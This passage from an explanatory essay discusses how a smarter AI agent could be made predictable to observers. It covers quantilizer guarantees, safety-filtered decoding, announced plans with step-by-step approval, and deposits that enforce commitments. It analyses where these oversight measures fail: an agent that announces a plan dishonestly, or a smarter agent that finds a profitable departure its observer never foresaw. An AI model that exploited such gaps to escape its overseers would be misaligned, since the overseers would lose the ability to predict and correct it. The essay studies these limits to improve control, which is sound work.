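The loss is larger when people rarely think of the best plans. If one person in a billion in the eleventh century would have thought of the design of an air conditioner, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 that drew on their ideas would choose it at most once in a hundred million tries. Reducing q to reach rarer ideas weakens the guarantee by the same factor. The guarantee also weakens if the agent draws separately at every step. With q = 0.1 and five steps, a disaster that requires a particular choice at each step could become 100,000 times as likely as under the base distribution. Drawing once from complete five-step plans keeps the factor at ten, but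 requires a base distribution over complete plans.

It is also unclear how to make a quantilizer. In a comment on a post about risk-averse AI from the research organization Forethought, one of the post's authors called training one an open problem. Something close to a quantilizer is possible when a language model writes text, because the model's own probabilities can serve as the base distribution. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* uses a classifier to estimate, for each possible next token, how safe the finished text would be. The system then draws only from the tokens that score above a threshold, and the resulting texts are safer in expectation than the unfiltered model's. If the tokens that pass have a combined share s of the model's probability, none becomes more than 1/s times as likely at that step. Unlike q, this share varies from token to token, so the filter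 may change some sentences much more than others.

### Telling the observer

The simplest way for a smarter agent to become predictable is to say what it will do. If Deep Blue had printed each move a minute before playing it, any spectator could have predicted the move exactly. The spectator would not have needed Deep Blue's skill, because Deep Blue would already have chosen the move. The basic argument still holds if the announcement counts as one of the spectator's aids, since a spectator with that aid could play as well as Deep Blue by copying its moves.

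A forecast based on an agent's announced plan depends on the agent's honesty and the stability of the situation. Suppose an observer is 95% sure that the agent means to carry out a twenty-step plan, and each step has a 2% chance of an unexpected event that forces a change. The chance that the agent carries out the whole plan as announced is 0.95 × 0.98^20, or about 63%. The agent could also announce what it would do in each contingency, but with only two possibilities at each step, a twenty-step plan has more than a million branches.

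An agent that sticks to an announced plan also gives up the chance to adapt when circumstances change. If a driver promises to take the highway, and there is a 10% chance of a jam that would make a detour 25 minutes faster, keeping the promise adds 2.5 minutes to the trip on average. An agent that instead announces each action just before taking it, and waits for approval, can respond to events but works more slowly. If a person spends one minute reviewing each of 10,000 actions, the job takes about 167 hours longer.

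How much an agent loses by announcing its move depends on who hears it. Ben loses nothing by telling his coach which side of the coin he is about to show, provided the coach doesn't tell Ann. An AI system that negotiates for a company could likewise show its plan to the company's overseers and hide it from the other side.

Other arrangements can give an agent reasons to keep its word. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) lists several that support cooperation, such as repeated dealings, outside incentives that change the payoffs, and commitments that the parties can't revoke. An agent might, for example, deposit $500 and forfeit it if it departs from its plan. That makes the plan credible as long as no departure is worth more than $500. An observer can often judge whether this is true of an agent no smarter than itself. But a smarter agent may find an opportunity that never occurred to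 the observer, so choosing a large enough deposit takes foresight that the observer lacks.

An observer who has a smarter agent's list of planned actions can easily notice departures from it by comparing each action with the next line, and can stop the agent at the first mismatch. This works even if the observer doesn't understand the plan's purpose, but then the observer also can't tell where the plan leads. That situation is the reverse of Vingean uncertainty, in which people are sure of the outcome but unsure of the moves.
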